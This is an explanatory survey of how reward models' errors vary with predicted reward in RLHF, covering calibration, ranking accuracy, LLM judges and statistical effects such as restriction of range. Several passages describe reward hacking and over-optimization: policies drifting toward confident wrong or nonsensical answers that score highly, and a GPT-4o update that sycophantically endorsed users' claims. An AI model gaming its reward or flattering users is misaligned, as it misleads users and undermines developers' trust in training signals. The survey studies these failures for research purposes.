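# How the error of learned reward models varies with the reward they predict

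## What does a reward model predict, and how is its error measured?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number rating how good the response is. Companies that train language models use these ratings in place of human judgment, which is too slow and expensive to collect at every step of training. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, developers train a reward model to predict those choices, and they then train a language model to produce responses that the reward model rates highly.

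A reward model's score is the predicted reward, or proxy reward. The true reward is the quality the score is meant to track. Researchers measure it with careful human judgment, a stronger judge model or, where the task allows, a check of correctness. The predicted and true rewards differ, possibly more at some levels of predicted reward than at others. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an early account of RLHF at the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) expected the very best responses to become harder to pick out as overall quality rose. If so, a reward model could be good at telling bad behavior from acceptable behavior but poor at ranking good behavior. Whether a given measurement supports this idea depends a good deal on how researchers define error.

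### Collecting comparisons

In the Anthropic work, crowdworkers held open-ended written conversations with language models, mostly with 52 billion parameters. At each turn, the worker picked the more helpful and honest of two possible replies, and the conversation continued from there. In a separate task, red-teaming, workers tried to provoke harmful behavior and picked the more harmful reply. Workers also marked how strongly they preferred their choice. Bai and colleagues discarded the comparisons with the weakest preference and treated each of the others simply as a win for one reply. The first batch contained 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons.

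These labels are noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The team had not expected the workers to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred replies with web addresses that did not work.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes newer ways to collect comparisons. Many teams now use judgments from an AI model instead of human labelers. In mathematics, developers can build pairs automatically by matching a correct answer with an incorrect one. Some teams collect a rating from 1 to 5 for every response and pair the top-rated response with a random lower one, but it is more common to ask which of two responses is better, and by how much, on a scale of five or eight steps. Developers also try to compare responses from the model family they are about to train, because each model has its own writing patterns.

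Whatever the format, the chosen response is marked only as better than the alternative it was compared with. The label is the same whether both responses are excellent or both are wrong.

### From comparisons to scores

To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x, and let d be the score gap r(x, A) − r(x, B). The assumption is that a labeler prefers A to B with probability

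P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

This is the logistic function, which equals 50% when the gap is zero and approaches 100% as the gap grows. A gap of 0.2 gives a preference rate of about 55%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

Developers then adjust the network's parameters to make the following loss as small as possible on average over the training pairs, with d now standing for the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one:

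loss = −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected) = ln(1 + e^(−d)).

The loss is 0.13 when the network separates a pair by 2 in the right direction, 0.60 when the gap is 0.2 in the right direction, and 2.13 when it is 2 in the wrong direction. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has magnitude 1 − P, which is 0.12 for the pair at 88% and 0.45 for the pair at 55%. The network therefore learns mostly from pairs that it scores almost equally or in the wrong order.

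The score therefore predicts how responses fare in comparisons. If labelers split 55 to 45 over a pair, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(55/45), or about 0.2, whether they disagreed about a misplaced comma or a fatal dose. A small flaw that every labeler notices can produce a larger gap than a serious flaw that half of them miss.

Giving each response a single number also limits which preferences a reward model can represent. Differences in reward add, so if the model predicts that 73% of labelers prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, it must predict that 88% prefer A to C. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states more generally that an exact Bradley–Terry fit exists only if the log-odds of the preferences sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. Where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, training produces a compromise that can reverse the order labelers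 would reach on reflection.

The formula uses only the gaps between scores, so raw scores have no fixed zero. Adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt leaves each d, and therefore the loss, unchanged. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) points out that such a shift also leaves ranking accuracy and the choice of the best response to that prompt unchanged. It does change any decision that pools responses to different prompts, such as keeping the highest-scoring 30% of a dataset. If a response to one prompt scores 3 and a response to another scores 1, that is therefore weak evidence that the first response is better.

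The offsets are large in practice. On HelpSteer2, a set of responses with human ratings, the average rating hardly differed between prompts, yet differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in the scores of six open reward models. The offsets do carry some information, however. On the older HelpSteer set, where human ratings do vary by prompt, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted from each score the mean score of reference responses to the same prompt. This kept the order within each prompt the same but made the top 30% of the pool worse by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4.

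*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of scale by replacing a response's score with its rank, which is the share of the base model's responses to the same prompt that score lower, with ties counting half. The paper calls this rank the "calibrated reward", but this is not the calibration of preference rates described below.

### Optimizing a policy against the scores

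A policy is a language model seen as a distribution over responses to a prompt. The base policy is the language model before any optimization against the reward model. The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-N sampling, which requires no further training of the policy. A developer draws N responses from the base policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. Bai and colleagues mostly used N = 16 when they collected data this way.

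Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more probable. Since the scores are only a proxy, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The policy then maximizes

average predicted reward − β × KL(policy, base policy).

The KL divergence in this penalty is the average, over responses from the optimized policy, of the logarithm of the factor by which optimization changed each response's probability. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the optimized policy concentrates on responses that were rare under the base policy. The coefficient β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. The exact solution multiplies the base probability of every response by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one, so a small β means strong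 optimization.

In an invented example, a user asks why the sky is blue, and the base policy gives each of five responses with equal probability. The true rewards are on the same scale as the reward model's scores, so the difference between two responses' true rewards determines how often an ideal judge would prefer one to the other.

| Response | True reward | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: correct, clear, well pitched | 3.0 | 2.0 |
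| B: correct, a little wordy | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| C: correct, leaves out a step | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| D: fluent, confident, wrong | −1.0 | 2.8 |
| E: off the subject | −2.0 | −1.5 |

The base policy averages a predicted reward of 1.50 and a true reward of 0.92. With β = 1, response E nearly vanishes and D rises to 40% of the output. Predicted reward rises to 2.38 and true reward to 1.12, because the gain from producing less E outweighs the loss from producing more D. With β = 0.2, D makes up 86% of the output, predicted reward reaches 2.73, and true reward falls to −0.50. Increasing N in best-of-N sampling moves the output in the same direction, because D is more likely to be among the samples and is selected whenever it is.

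This is over-optimization, where predicted reward keeps rising while true reward stalls or falls. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) defines it by a threshold of optimization strength beyond which true reward drops while predicted reward and KL divergence still increase. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a similar example with five outputs and a proxy that scores rare, bad ones too highly. As N increases, best-of-N sampling first raises true reward from about 0.31 to 0.68, then lowers it toward 0.10.

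Over-optimization differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones from the same task. Lambert notes in *Lecture 9* that an over-optimized policy improves on the proxy even for held-out prompts; the fault is in what the proxy measures. Lambert's example is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI shipped on April 25, 2025 and rolled back three days later because the model endorsed nearly anything users told it. The offline benchmarks had looked good, but a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had overpowered the other rewards.

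Developers can look for the effect without new human labels. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimized policies against only one of them. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores. The test can understate the problem because reward models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

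### Measures of error

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the truly better response higher. In the table, the model orders six of the ten pairs correctly. To find out whether accuracy varies with the score, researchers compute it within a band of scores, for instance only for pairs where both responses score above some threshold. Bai and colleagues did this and found lower accuracy at higher thresholds.

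Accuracy gives every wrongly ordered pair the same weight. The model in the table puts both B and D above A, and each counts as one error, but a developer who acted on the first would lose 0.4 of true reward, while acting on the second would lose 4.0. Accuracy also depends on how far apart the paired responses are, and pairs within a narrow band are close almost by definition. High accuracy on a general benchmark does not guarantee good training results either. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, finds that its accuracy scores strongly predict best-of-N results, but that high accuracy is necessary, not sufficient, for good RLHF. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the leading reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse policies after training.

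A reward model is well calibrated if the size of the score gap between two responses matches how often people prefer the higher-scoring one. To check this, researchers group pairs by score gap and compare the observed rate with the rate the logistic formula implies, which is 73% for a gap of 1. Anthropic's reward models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated. Those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and red-teaming data were slightly under-confident, meaning that people preferred the higher-scoring response somewhat more often than the gap implied.

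Many papers summarize the comparison as an expected calibration error, the average distance between predicted confidence and observed accuracy. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on ordinary users' conversations, reports an error below 3%. It calculates this error after passing the reward gaps through a logistic curve with two fitted parameters, so the low error shows that larger gaps mean more reliable choices, but not whether the raw gaps were the right size.

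A reward model can be well calibrated but of little use. One that gave every pair a gap of 0.2 and was right 55% of the time would have no calibration error. Among real reward models, calibration and usefulness tend to go together, though *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) finds the correlation imperfect. Averaging over all pairs can also hide errors, because overconfidence among high scores can offset underconfidence among low ones. Calibration is also usually measured against the labelers' own choices. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* observes that if labelers systematically favor a familiar format, Bradley–Terry scores can represent that habit perfectly. The reward model would then pass a calibration test against those labelers while scoring the wrong thing.

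The response curve shows how true reward varies with the rank of a response by predicted reward. To measure it, a researcher samples many responses to each prompt from the base policy, ranks them by predicted reward, measures the true reward of each, and averages over prompts at each rank. *Whether or Where?* (2026) writes the curve as Q(u), the expected true reward of a response at quantile u of predicted reward, so Q(0.9) describes responses with a higher predicted reward than 90% of responses to the same prompt. A perfect reward model would give a curve that never falls. For the five responses in the table, the curve runs −2.0, 2.0, 3.0, 2.6, −1.0, so it rises steeply, flattens, and then drops sharply at the last step.

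Ranking responses within each prompt removes the problem of offsets between prompts, and the curve is enough to calculate how best-of-N will perform. It carries no information about calibration, since doubling every score, or rescaling the scores in any other way that keeps their order, leaves it unchanged. Because the curve is an average, it can look flat at the top either because the highest-scoring responses are all equally good or because a few very bad responses offset some real improvements. The number of samples also limits how much of the top of the ranking the curve can cover, so a pool of 100 responses per prompt cannot show what happens in the top thousandth.

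### Spotting bad responses and ranking good ones

The suspicion about reward models concerns two tasks that a single accuracy figure combines. Spotting bad behavior means comparing responses from different parts of the range of true reward, such as C and E. Ranking near-optimal behavior means comparing responses within the upper part of that range, such as A and B. Reward models can spot bad behavior even in unfamiliar text. When Bai and colleagues scored utterances from a public set of adversarial chatbot conversations, which probably differed a good deal from the training data, the utterances that people had marked as harmful received clearly lower scores. Accuracy on a benchmark made mostly of pairs that set good responses against bad ones will therefore be high even if the model ranks the good responses poorly.

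If D's score in the table were −1.2 instead of 2.8, the model would fit the suspected pattern. It would score every good response above every bad one, and its only mistake in ten pairs would be to put B above A. Best-of-N with a large N would then return B and lose 0.4 against the best available answer, which is a real but mild loss, much smaller than the one D causes at its original score.

With that original score restored, the location of the model's errors depends on whether the responses are sorted by predicted or true reward. Sorted by predicted reward, the top three are D, B and A, and the model gets all three pairs among them wrong. Sorted by true reward, the top three are A, B and C, and it gets two of the three pairs right. D accounts for most of the difference. It is a bad response with a high score, so the model's error on it falls at the top under the first sorting and at the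 bottom under the second. In terms of the tasks, overrating D is a failure to spot bad behavior, even though D is among the highest-scored responses.

Such cases also occur in practice. On a test of helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the worst error Bai and colleagues found was on a question about how American presidential elections work. In one reply, the writer admitted not knowing. The other reply was fluent but gave the wrong number of electors, and the reward models scored it much higher. People had written both replies, but the training data contained only model-written text, which may explain why the error was so large.

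A developer who wants to know what a policy will drift toward needs to look at the responses with high predicted reward, whatever their quality, because optimization selects by predicted reward. Someone asking whether a reward model can tell good work from excellent work needs responses known to be good from evidence independent of the model. Anthropic sorted responses by predicted reward in its accuracy test with rising thresholds, so the top band could contain responses like D alongside responses like A and B.

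## Are reward models less accurate among the responses they score highest?

Most published measurements find that reward models rank two responses less accurately when both score highly or come from a stronger model. They are usually accurate when one response is good and the other is plainly bad. However, researchers have selected the good responses in quite different ways, and some of the low accuracy figures reflect ties, a change of prompts or well-disguised bad answers rather than errors in ranking good responses.

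### The Anthropic results

Bai and colleagues were the first to report clearly that a reward model agreed with crowdworkers less often as the minimum score for both replies rose. They suggested three reasons: good replies may be harder to tell apart, the training data contain few of them, and two high-scoring replies tend to have similar scores. Similar scores lower accuracy anywhere on the scale. *WildReward*, for instance, reached 87% accuracy on the half of its predictions where the score gap exceeded 0.2.

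The threshold test has other weaknesses. Because of the offsets between prompts, a single threshold selects certain conversations as well as certain replies. Raising the threshold may therefore change the mix of topics, and some topics may be harder to judge. The test also measures accuracy as agreement with crowdworkers, so if they choose less consistently when both replies are good, measured accuracy will fall even for a perfect reward model.

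Accuracy also fell when the team sorted the data by source instead of by score. The first set of replies came from the initial language model, without reinforcement learning. The second came from best-of-N sampling with that model, and the third from policies that Anthropic retrained with reinforcement learning roughly every week for five weeks. A reward model trained on all three sets scored each set higher than the last, but its accuracy on held-out comparisons fell from 74% on the first set to 70% on the second and 67% on the third. Guessing would give 50%, so the reward model lost nearly a third of its advantage over chance.

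This result avoids the problem of a threshold on the model's own scores, but the sets differ in more than quality. The reward model had 86,000 comparisons from the initial model, 54,000 from best-of-N sampling and only 22,000 from the weekly policies, so it had the least data where it did worst. Nearly half of the first set came from red-teaming, while the third set contained none. If the test sets kept that mix, the task changed along with the quality of the replies. Noisy labels also limit all of these accuracy figures. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, put the ceiling on older preference test sets, including Anthropic's, at 60% to 70% because labelers disagree. A score of 67% may therefore be close to the best any model could do on those labels.

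Bai and colleagues compared the scores of two reward models trained on separate halves of the data. They used policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and in every case the two models' scores agreed early in policy training and diverged later. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. When a small policy was trained against an equally small reward model, the 52-billion-parameter reward model eventually gave the policy's output low scores.

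The policy's scores rise during training, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of a high score from the effect of unfamiliar text. It also compares average scores and does not test whether either model can rank two good replies correctly. The team capped replies in these runs at 32 tokens, or about two dozen words, which leaves little room for the differences between a good long answer and an excellent one.

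Anthropic also compared the reward model's scores with human preferences. Crowdworkers talked with versions of the policy from different points in training and chose between their replies. The team converted both the choices and the scores to Elo ratings, which express win rates as rating differences, as in chess. The policies improved, but the crowdworkers' choices showed much smaller gains than the reward model predicted.

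Much of that discrepancy came from the prompts. During training, the policy wrote only the final reply in a conversation that other models had produced. In the crowdworker test, the competing policies wrote every reply, so the conversations were different. When the team scored the conversations that the crowdworkers had judged, the predicted gains shrank considerably. Counting only which reply the reward model preferred in each pair, and not by how much, made little further difference. The remaining discrepancy was disagreement between the reward model and the crowdworkers about the same replies.

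Bai and colleagues concluded that reward models become less calibrated and less robust at higher scores. The split-data experiment supports this, as does the comparison with crowdworkers once the effect of the change in prompts is removed. One of the two plots they cite, the calibration plot, does not bear on the claim because it groups pairs by the gap between the two scores, not by how high the scores are.

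### High scores and judged win rates

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, estimated the point at which high scores stop being informative. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, with several ways of processing the reward and tested ten checkpoints for each. They used a preference score rather than the raw reward. This score is the Bradley–Terry probability that a labeler would choose the policy's response over a reference response to the same prompt. The reference responses came from the model before reinforcement learning, and by default they averaged the score over ten of them. A preference score of 0.8 corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.4 and, if the reward model is well calibrated, to a win rate of about 80%. Because both responses answer the same prompt, any offset in the reward for that prompt cancels out.

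To find the actual win rate, Fu and colleagues had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compare the policy's responses with the reference model's responses on 256 test prompts. They ran each comparison twice, reversing the order of the responses the second time. Preference scores tracked the win rates at first, but above about 0.8 the relationship weakened, and a higher score was no longer good evidence of a better policy.

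The 0.8 figure comes from one small reward model that ordered only about 70% of test pairs correctly, and a better model might stay reliable for longer. The exact point where this model stops being reliable is also uncertain, because with 256 prompts, sampling error alone gives an 80% win rate a margin of about plus or minus five percentage points. The judge adds further noise. In a separate experiment with GPT-5-nano as the judge, two of the researchers labeled 200 comparisons, and each agreed with the judge about 75% of the time. As in the Anthropic experiment, policies reached high scores only after more training, so the text became less familiar to the reward model as the scores rose.

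The result also comes from comparing a policy's responses with those of a fixed, fairly weak reference. A reward model that overstates how often the policy beats that reference might still rank two of the policy's own responses correctly. Testing whether it does requires pairs in which both responses are good.

### Pairs from a strong model and a weak one

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *Chasing the Tail* and found a large difference. They computed rewards from rubrics rather than with a network trained on comparisons. Each rubric lists yes-or-no criteria for a particular prompt, each with a weight from 1 to 3. For a medical question, the criteria might include naming the right diagnosis and recognizing an emergency. A language model checks which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share met. In the simplest version, GPT-4.1 wrote the rubric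 from the prompt alone.

Using 1,000 prompts, the researchers checked how often these initial rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on which of two responses was better. For the high-reward region they used pairs from Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and for the low-reward region they used pairs from Qwen3-8B-Base, the same model before the later training that makes it a capable assistant. The rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on 40.3% of the high-reward pairs and 66.2% of the low-reward pairs.

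The first figure is below 50%, but 50% is the wrong benchmark because Zhang and colleagues counted ties as errors. They graded every pair five times and took a majority vote. A rubric with a dozen criteria can produce only a limited number of scores, and two strong responses may well meet all the same criteria. Suppose that the rubrics ordered 70% of the untied pairs correctly in both regions. Ties in 42% of the high-region pairs and 5% of the low-region pairs would then give almost exactly the published figures, and the whole difference between the regions would come from how often the rubrics produced ties.

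During training, a tie between two responses pushes the policy toward neither, while a wrong ordering pushes it toward the worse one. Rubrics that give equal scores to most pairs of good responses would therefore slow improvement near the top of the quality range, but would not by themselves make the policy worse.

The two regions also come from different generators. Qwen3-8B is clearly the stronger model. On one set of general prompts, GPT-4.1 chose the base model's response over Qwen3-8B's only 5.2% of the time. But the two models also differ in style and in how much their responses vary across attempts, and two responses from Qwen3-8B may be more alike than two from the base model. The experiment compares typical outputs from a strong model and a weak one; it does not sort responses from a single policy by score.

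### Language models as judges

Many developers now prompt a language model to act as a judge, either grading a response or choosing between two. The judge can supply the reward in training. Several recent studies have measured where judges make mistakes, and ties strongly affect the studies' results too.

*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) counts ties and errors separately. It asks language models to compare pairs of passages from search results that people had already graded for relevance. The models called more ties between a best and an acceptable passage than between a best and an unacceptable one. Their failures were mostly ties, and they rarely chose the worse passage. With ties left out, a Qwen model was right 93% of the time on one test collection, and even the weakest model was right more than 85% of the time. The models' stated confidence was almost the same for right and wrong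 judgments, so it was little help in finding mistakes.

Ties are even more common when a judge rates each response on its own. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports ratings from 12 judge models on responses to 5,000 prompts, with GPT-4's preferences as the standard. The preferred responses nearly always received high ratings, often above 8 out of 10, but some judges also gave the rejected responses an average between 7 and 8. On a scale from 1 to 5, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated the preferred response strictly higher only 50.1% of the time, and the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2.5 did so 16.9% of the time. Ratings bunched near the top of the scale barely distinguish good responses from excellent ones. Much of this problem comes from rating the responses separately, and comparing them side by side can reduce it.

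Language models used as judges show a similar weakness when they rank whole systems. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a paper on evaluating search engines, discusses earlier work by Clarke and Dietz showing that their judgments did not reliably identify the best systems, even though the resulting rankings often correlate strongly with human rankings overall. A high overall correlation is easy to obtain when ranking many systems of very different quality, because most of it comes from separating the weak systems from the strong ones.

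One large study found a different pattern, with a model least accurate on the low-quality essays. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) tested Gemma on 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Gemma sorted the essays into low, medium and high bands, and its choices were compared with the bands assigned by ETS, which runs the test. Gemma was right on 57.6% of the low essays, 84.9% of the medium essays and 73.0% of the high essays. Nearly all its errors were off by one band, and it used the middle band too often.

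Those figures group the essays by their true band. Grouping them by the band Gemma assigned gives a different order. The study's published shares imply that about 81% of the essays Gemma placed in the high band belonged there, compared with about 77% for the medium band and 74% for the low band, so by this measure Gemma's high scores were its most reliable. However, sorting essays into bands is a coarse task, and a model can place strong essays in the high band without being able to pick the best among them. The people who wrote these essays also weren't trying to raise Gemma's score.

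### Telling good responses from bad ones

The evidence that reward models can detect bad behavior is stronger, though less uniform than one might conclude from a single benchmark score. Part of that evidence is that Anthropic's reward models gave lower scores to harmful chatbot utterances, but Bai and colleagues compared utterances that followed different user messages. If harmful replies tend to follow hostile messages, a reward model that gives low scores to hostile conversations would produce the same pattern.

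RewardBench (Lambert et al., 2024) avoids that problem by pairing a better and a worse response to the same prompt. Its Chat section contains mostly easy pairs, such as a strong model's response and a much weaker model's. The Chat Hard section contains closer pairs and trick cases. The best reward model at the time, ArmoRM, scored 96.9% on Chat and 76.8% on Chat Hard. Many others scored above 95% on Chat and below 60% on Chat Hard.

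Three small sets of pairs come close to testing the effect of quality directly. They use responses that GPT-4 had rated from 1 to 10 for a chatbot test called MT-Bench. The easy set pairs responses rated 10 with responses rated 1, the medium set pairs 9s with responses rated 2 to 5, and the hard set pairs 7s and 8s with 5s and 6s. Two of the weaker models show a steady decline:

| Ratings of the two responses | Number of pairs | Ziya-LLaMA-7B-Reward | SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct |
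|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 1 | 28 | 92.9% | 89.3% |
| 9 and 2–5 | 40 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 7–8 and 5–6 | 37 | 67.6% | 59.5% |

Stronger models did much better on the hard set, with ArmoRM scoring 86.5% and Starling-RM-34B scoring 91.9%. The set has only 37 pairs, so each pair changes a model's score by almost three percentage points. It also contains no responses rated 9 or 10, so it tests whether a model can tell decent responses from mediocre ones. The decline in the table shows that smaller differences in quality are harder to detect, but it provides no evidence about the top of the range.

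Newer models are very accurate when answers are either right or wrong. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 60 combinations of judge model, prompt and rating scale. The combinations classified 96.5% of answers correctly on average, and the worst classified 92.7% correctly. Switching models changed accuracy by an average of only 1.2 percentage points overall but by 12.7 points on ambiguous items. On items where almost all the judges agreed, some models always gave the lenient verdict and others never did. Very high overall accuracy can therefore hide large differences between models on hard cases, though the hard cases in this study were ambiguous answers, not especially good ones.

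In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both discriminative ability and specificity on the same prompts. They used a part of RewardBench 2 made up of questions with several right answers, such as a request to name a 2019 Wimbledon winner. Discriminative ability is the chance that a right answer outscores a wrong one, and specificity is the chance that two equally good answers get the same score. They ignored any gap smaller than 10% of the spread of scores on that prompt.

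Across four widely used reward models, discriminative ability ranged from 93.3% to 99.2% and specificity from 35.4% to 45.2%. The models almost always put right answers above wrong ones, but they usually scored equivalent answers differently. In the Wimbledon example, one model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. It gave Jack Sock, who did not win a title that year, −18.8, a higher score than Farah's.

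Differences of this kind matter because a policy can learn to exploit them. Djokovic is a more famous name than Farah, and a reward model that gives famous names higher scores will reward a policy for using them. But low specificity does not show that a model ranks good answers poorly, since two equally good answers have no correct order. The problem also extends to wrong answers. Viswanathan and colleagues treated all the wrong answers to a prompt as equally bad, so the figure combines pairs of right answers with pairs of wrong ones. It shows that these models give different scores to answers of equal quality, but not that they do so more among the responses they score highest.

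How accurately a reward model detects bad behavior also depends on what it was trained to reward. On RewardBench's safety tests, ArmoRM scored a refusal above a dangerous answer 93% of the time, while UltraRM-13b, a reward model focused on helpfulness, did so only 18% of the time. Bai and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own models. Those trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and those trained mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance on helpfulness comparisons. A reward model trained on the wrong data can give harmful responses some of its highest scores.

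### Bad responses that look good

Anthropic's reward models made their most confident mistakes on answers that looked good. They reached 86% accuracy on the test of helpful, honest and harmless behavior, above the average human score of 75% that another research group had reported. The remaining errors included three in which the model confidently scored a polished, thorough but misleading reply above one that admitted ignorance.

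The worst example was the question about American presidential elections. The reply the models favored gave the total number of electors as 270 and the number needed to win as 250, but the correct figures are 538 and 270. The honest "I don't know" was of little use to the person asking, and a crowdworker who didn't check the numbers could easily have made the same choice as the models.

Reward models score lower on Chat Hard than on Chat mostly because they give high scores to bad answers that look good, rather than because they have difficulty choosing between two good ones. Of the 456 pairs in Chat Hard, 319 are adversarial, meaning that someone built them to fool a judge. In many of these, the worse response is well written but answers a slightly different question. Starling-RM-34B got 91.9% of the hard MT-Bench pairs right, but only 31.3% on one adversarial set of this kind. ArmoRM scored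 between 66% and 77% on the adversarial sets and 93% on a set of ordinary comparisons from the same source.

Policies can also produce such answers during training. When Fu and colleagues trained on the raw reward, the scores kept rising while the judged win rate fell. When one user asked for slides on the use of computer chips in aerospace and defense, the policy replied with a string of technical and space-related words that made almost no sense. Another user, who wanted to compare the cost of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, got a long description of Caribbean beaches with no prices.

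Simply drawing more samples can produce similar cases. *Fixing the Broken Compass* (2025) follows a handful of questions as the number of sampled answers grows. For some of them, the reward model at first scored a correct answer highest, but a new, incorrect answer then scored higher and was selected instead. The paper finds that reward models have particular trouble with wrong answers that the policy seldom produces, and a larger sample is more likely to include them.

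## How much of the drop would appear if error were equal everywhere?

A reward model would agree less often with human labels on pairs of high-scoring responses even if its errors were the same size at every level of quality. High-scoring responses tend to be close together, and any scorer has more trouble ranking close pairs. The highest scores in a large set also overstate true reward, because noise is more likely to have raised them than lowered them. These two effects could produce accuracy drops as large as most of the published ones, so the drops alone do not show that reward models judge good responses badly.

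### Close pairs lower accuracy at both ends

Suppose true rewards follow a standard normal distribution on the Bradley–Terry scale. Even a scorer that outputs the true reward mismatches a label whenever the labeler picks the worse response. For two responses drawn at random, the true rewards differ by about 1.1 on average, and this scorer matches about 73% of labels. If both responses come from the top tenth, the average difference is 0.43, and the scorer matches about 60%. Statisticians call this effect restriction of range.

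A scorer that makes mistakes would show the drop even with perfect labels. Suppose the true reward is standard normal and the scorer adds independent standard normal noise, so its error has the same spread for good and bad responses. It would order 75% of random pairs correctly, but only 62% of pairs from the top tenth.

| Both responses drawn from | Perfect scorer: labels matched | Noisy scorer: pairs in true order |
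|---|---|---|
| All responses | 73% | 75% |
| Top half | 65% | 67% |
| Top tenth | 60% | 62% |
| Top hundredth | 58% | 59% |
| Middle tenth | 52% | 52% |
| Bottom tenth | 60% | 62% |

In this example, the noisy scorer's figures are the same whether the top tenth of responses is chosen by true or predicted reward.

The bottom tenth gives the same result as the top tenth, so restriction of range does not make good responses harder to rank than bad ones here. The middle tenth is worse than either, because responses are most crowded there. Bai and colleagues required both responses to score above a rising threshold, which corresponds to moving down the first four rows of the table. Requiring both to score below a falling threshold would produce a similar drop.

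But the symmetry depends on the bell curve. A capable policy may write mostly good responses and a few very bad ones, which crowds the top of the range and stretches out the bottom. As an extreme case, suppose each response falls short of a perfect answer by an amount that follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The perfect scorer, whose error is zero everywhere, would then match 69% of labels on pairs from the bottom tenth and only 51% on pairs from the top tenth, which fits the suspected pattern.

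The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's comparison by source, where accuracy fell from 74% on the initial model's replies to 67% on those from the weekly policies. If true rewards are normally distributed, even a perfect scorer's agreement with the labels would fall by that much if the standard deviation among replies to the same prompt shrank by a little under 40%. Some shrinkage is plausible because reinforcement learning can make a policy's replies more alike, but we can't tell from the accuracy figures how much occurred.

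### High scores overstate quality even with uniform noise

Restriction of range concerns the order of two responses. A separate effect concerns how far a high score can be trusted. For the noisy scorer, the expected true reward of a response with score s is

expected true reward = s × (variance of true reward) / (variance of true reward + variance of noise) = s / 2.

A response with a score of 3 therefore has an expected true reward of 1.5. A score of 1 overstates the true reward by 0.5 on average and a score of 3 overstates it by 1.5, even though the noise is the same at every score. This effect is called regression to the mean, and it also applies to negative scores. A response with a score of −3 has an expected true reward of −1.5, and its true reward is usually higher than its score.

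Developers mostly see the effect among high predicted rewards, because they select responses with high scores. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem the optimizer's curse in 2006. Someone who chooses the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased. With the noisy scorer, the best of 16 responses has an average predicted reward of 2.50 and an average true reward of 1.25. For the best of 100, the averages are 3.55 and 1.77. The gap between predicted and true reward keeps growing, but true reward also keeps rising, so a growing gap alone does not show over-optimization.

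Regression to the mean could explain why crowdworkers saw smaller improvements in Anthropic's policies than the reward model predicted. It explains less well why Fu and colleagues found that preference scores above about 0.8 stopped being good evidence of a higher win rate. If only half of each predicted reward gap were real, a preference score of 0.8 would correspond to a win rate of 67% and a score of 0.9 to one of 75%, so the win rate would be lower than predicted but would still rise. A plateau therefore suggests either that errors grow with the score or that very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution.

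A trained reward model can also learn to correct for its own noise. The Bradley–Terry loss penalizes confident mistakes, so a network that is often wrong about large gaps can lower its loss by predicting smaller ones. The noisy scorer could do the same by dividing all its scores by 2. A response scored 1.5 would then have an expected true reward of 1.5, which removes the exaggeration without changing the ranking. Anthropic's helpfulness-only reward models were very well calibrated, so they probably exaggerated little on pairs like those in their training data. Once a policy starts producing responses unlike that data, the noise may be larger than the model learned to correct for.

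### How accuracy changes with the quality gap

Reward models do lose accuracy on closer pairs in practice. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, describe how Meta trained a family of open chat models with more than a million human comparisons. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two versions of the model, and marked how much better their choice was. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Accuracy on held-out comparisons fell steadily with the strength of the preference:

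| Annotator's rating of the chosen response | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs | Safety model on safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

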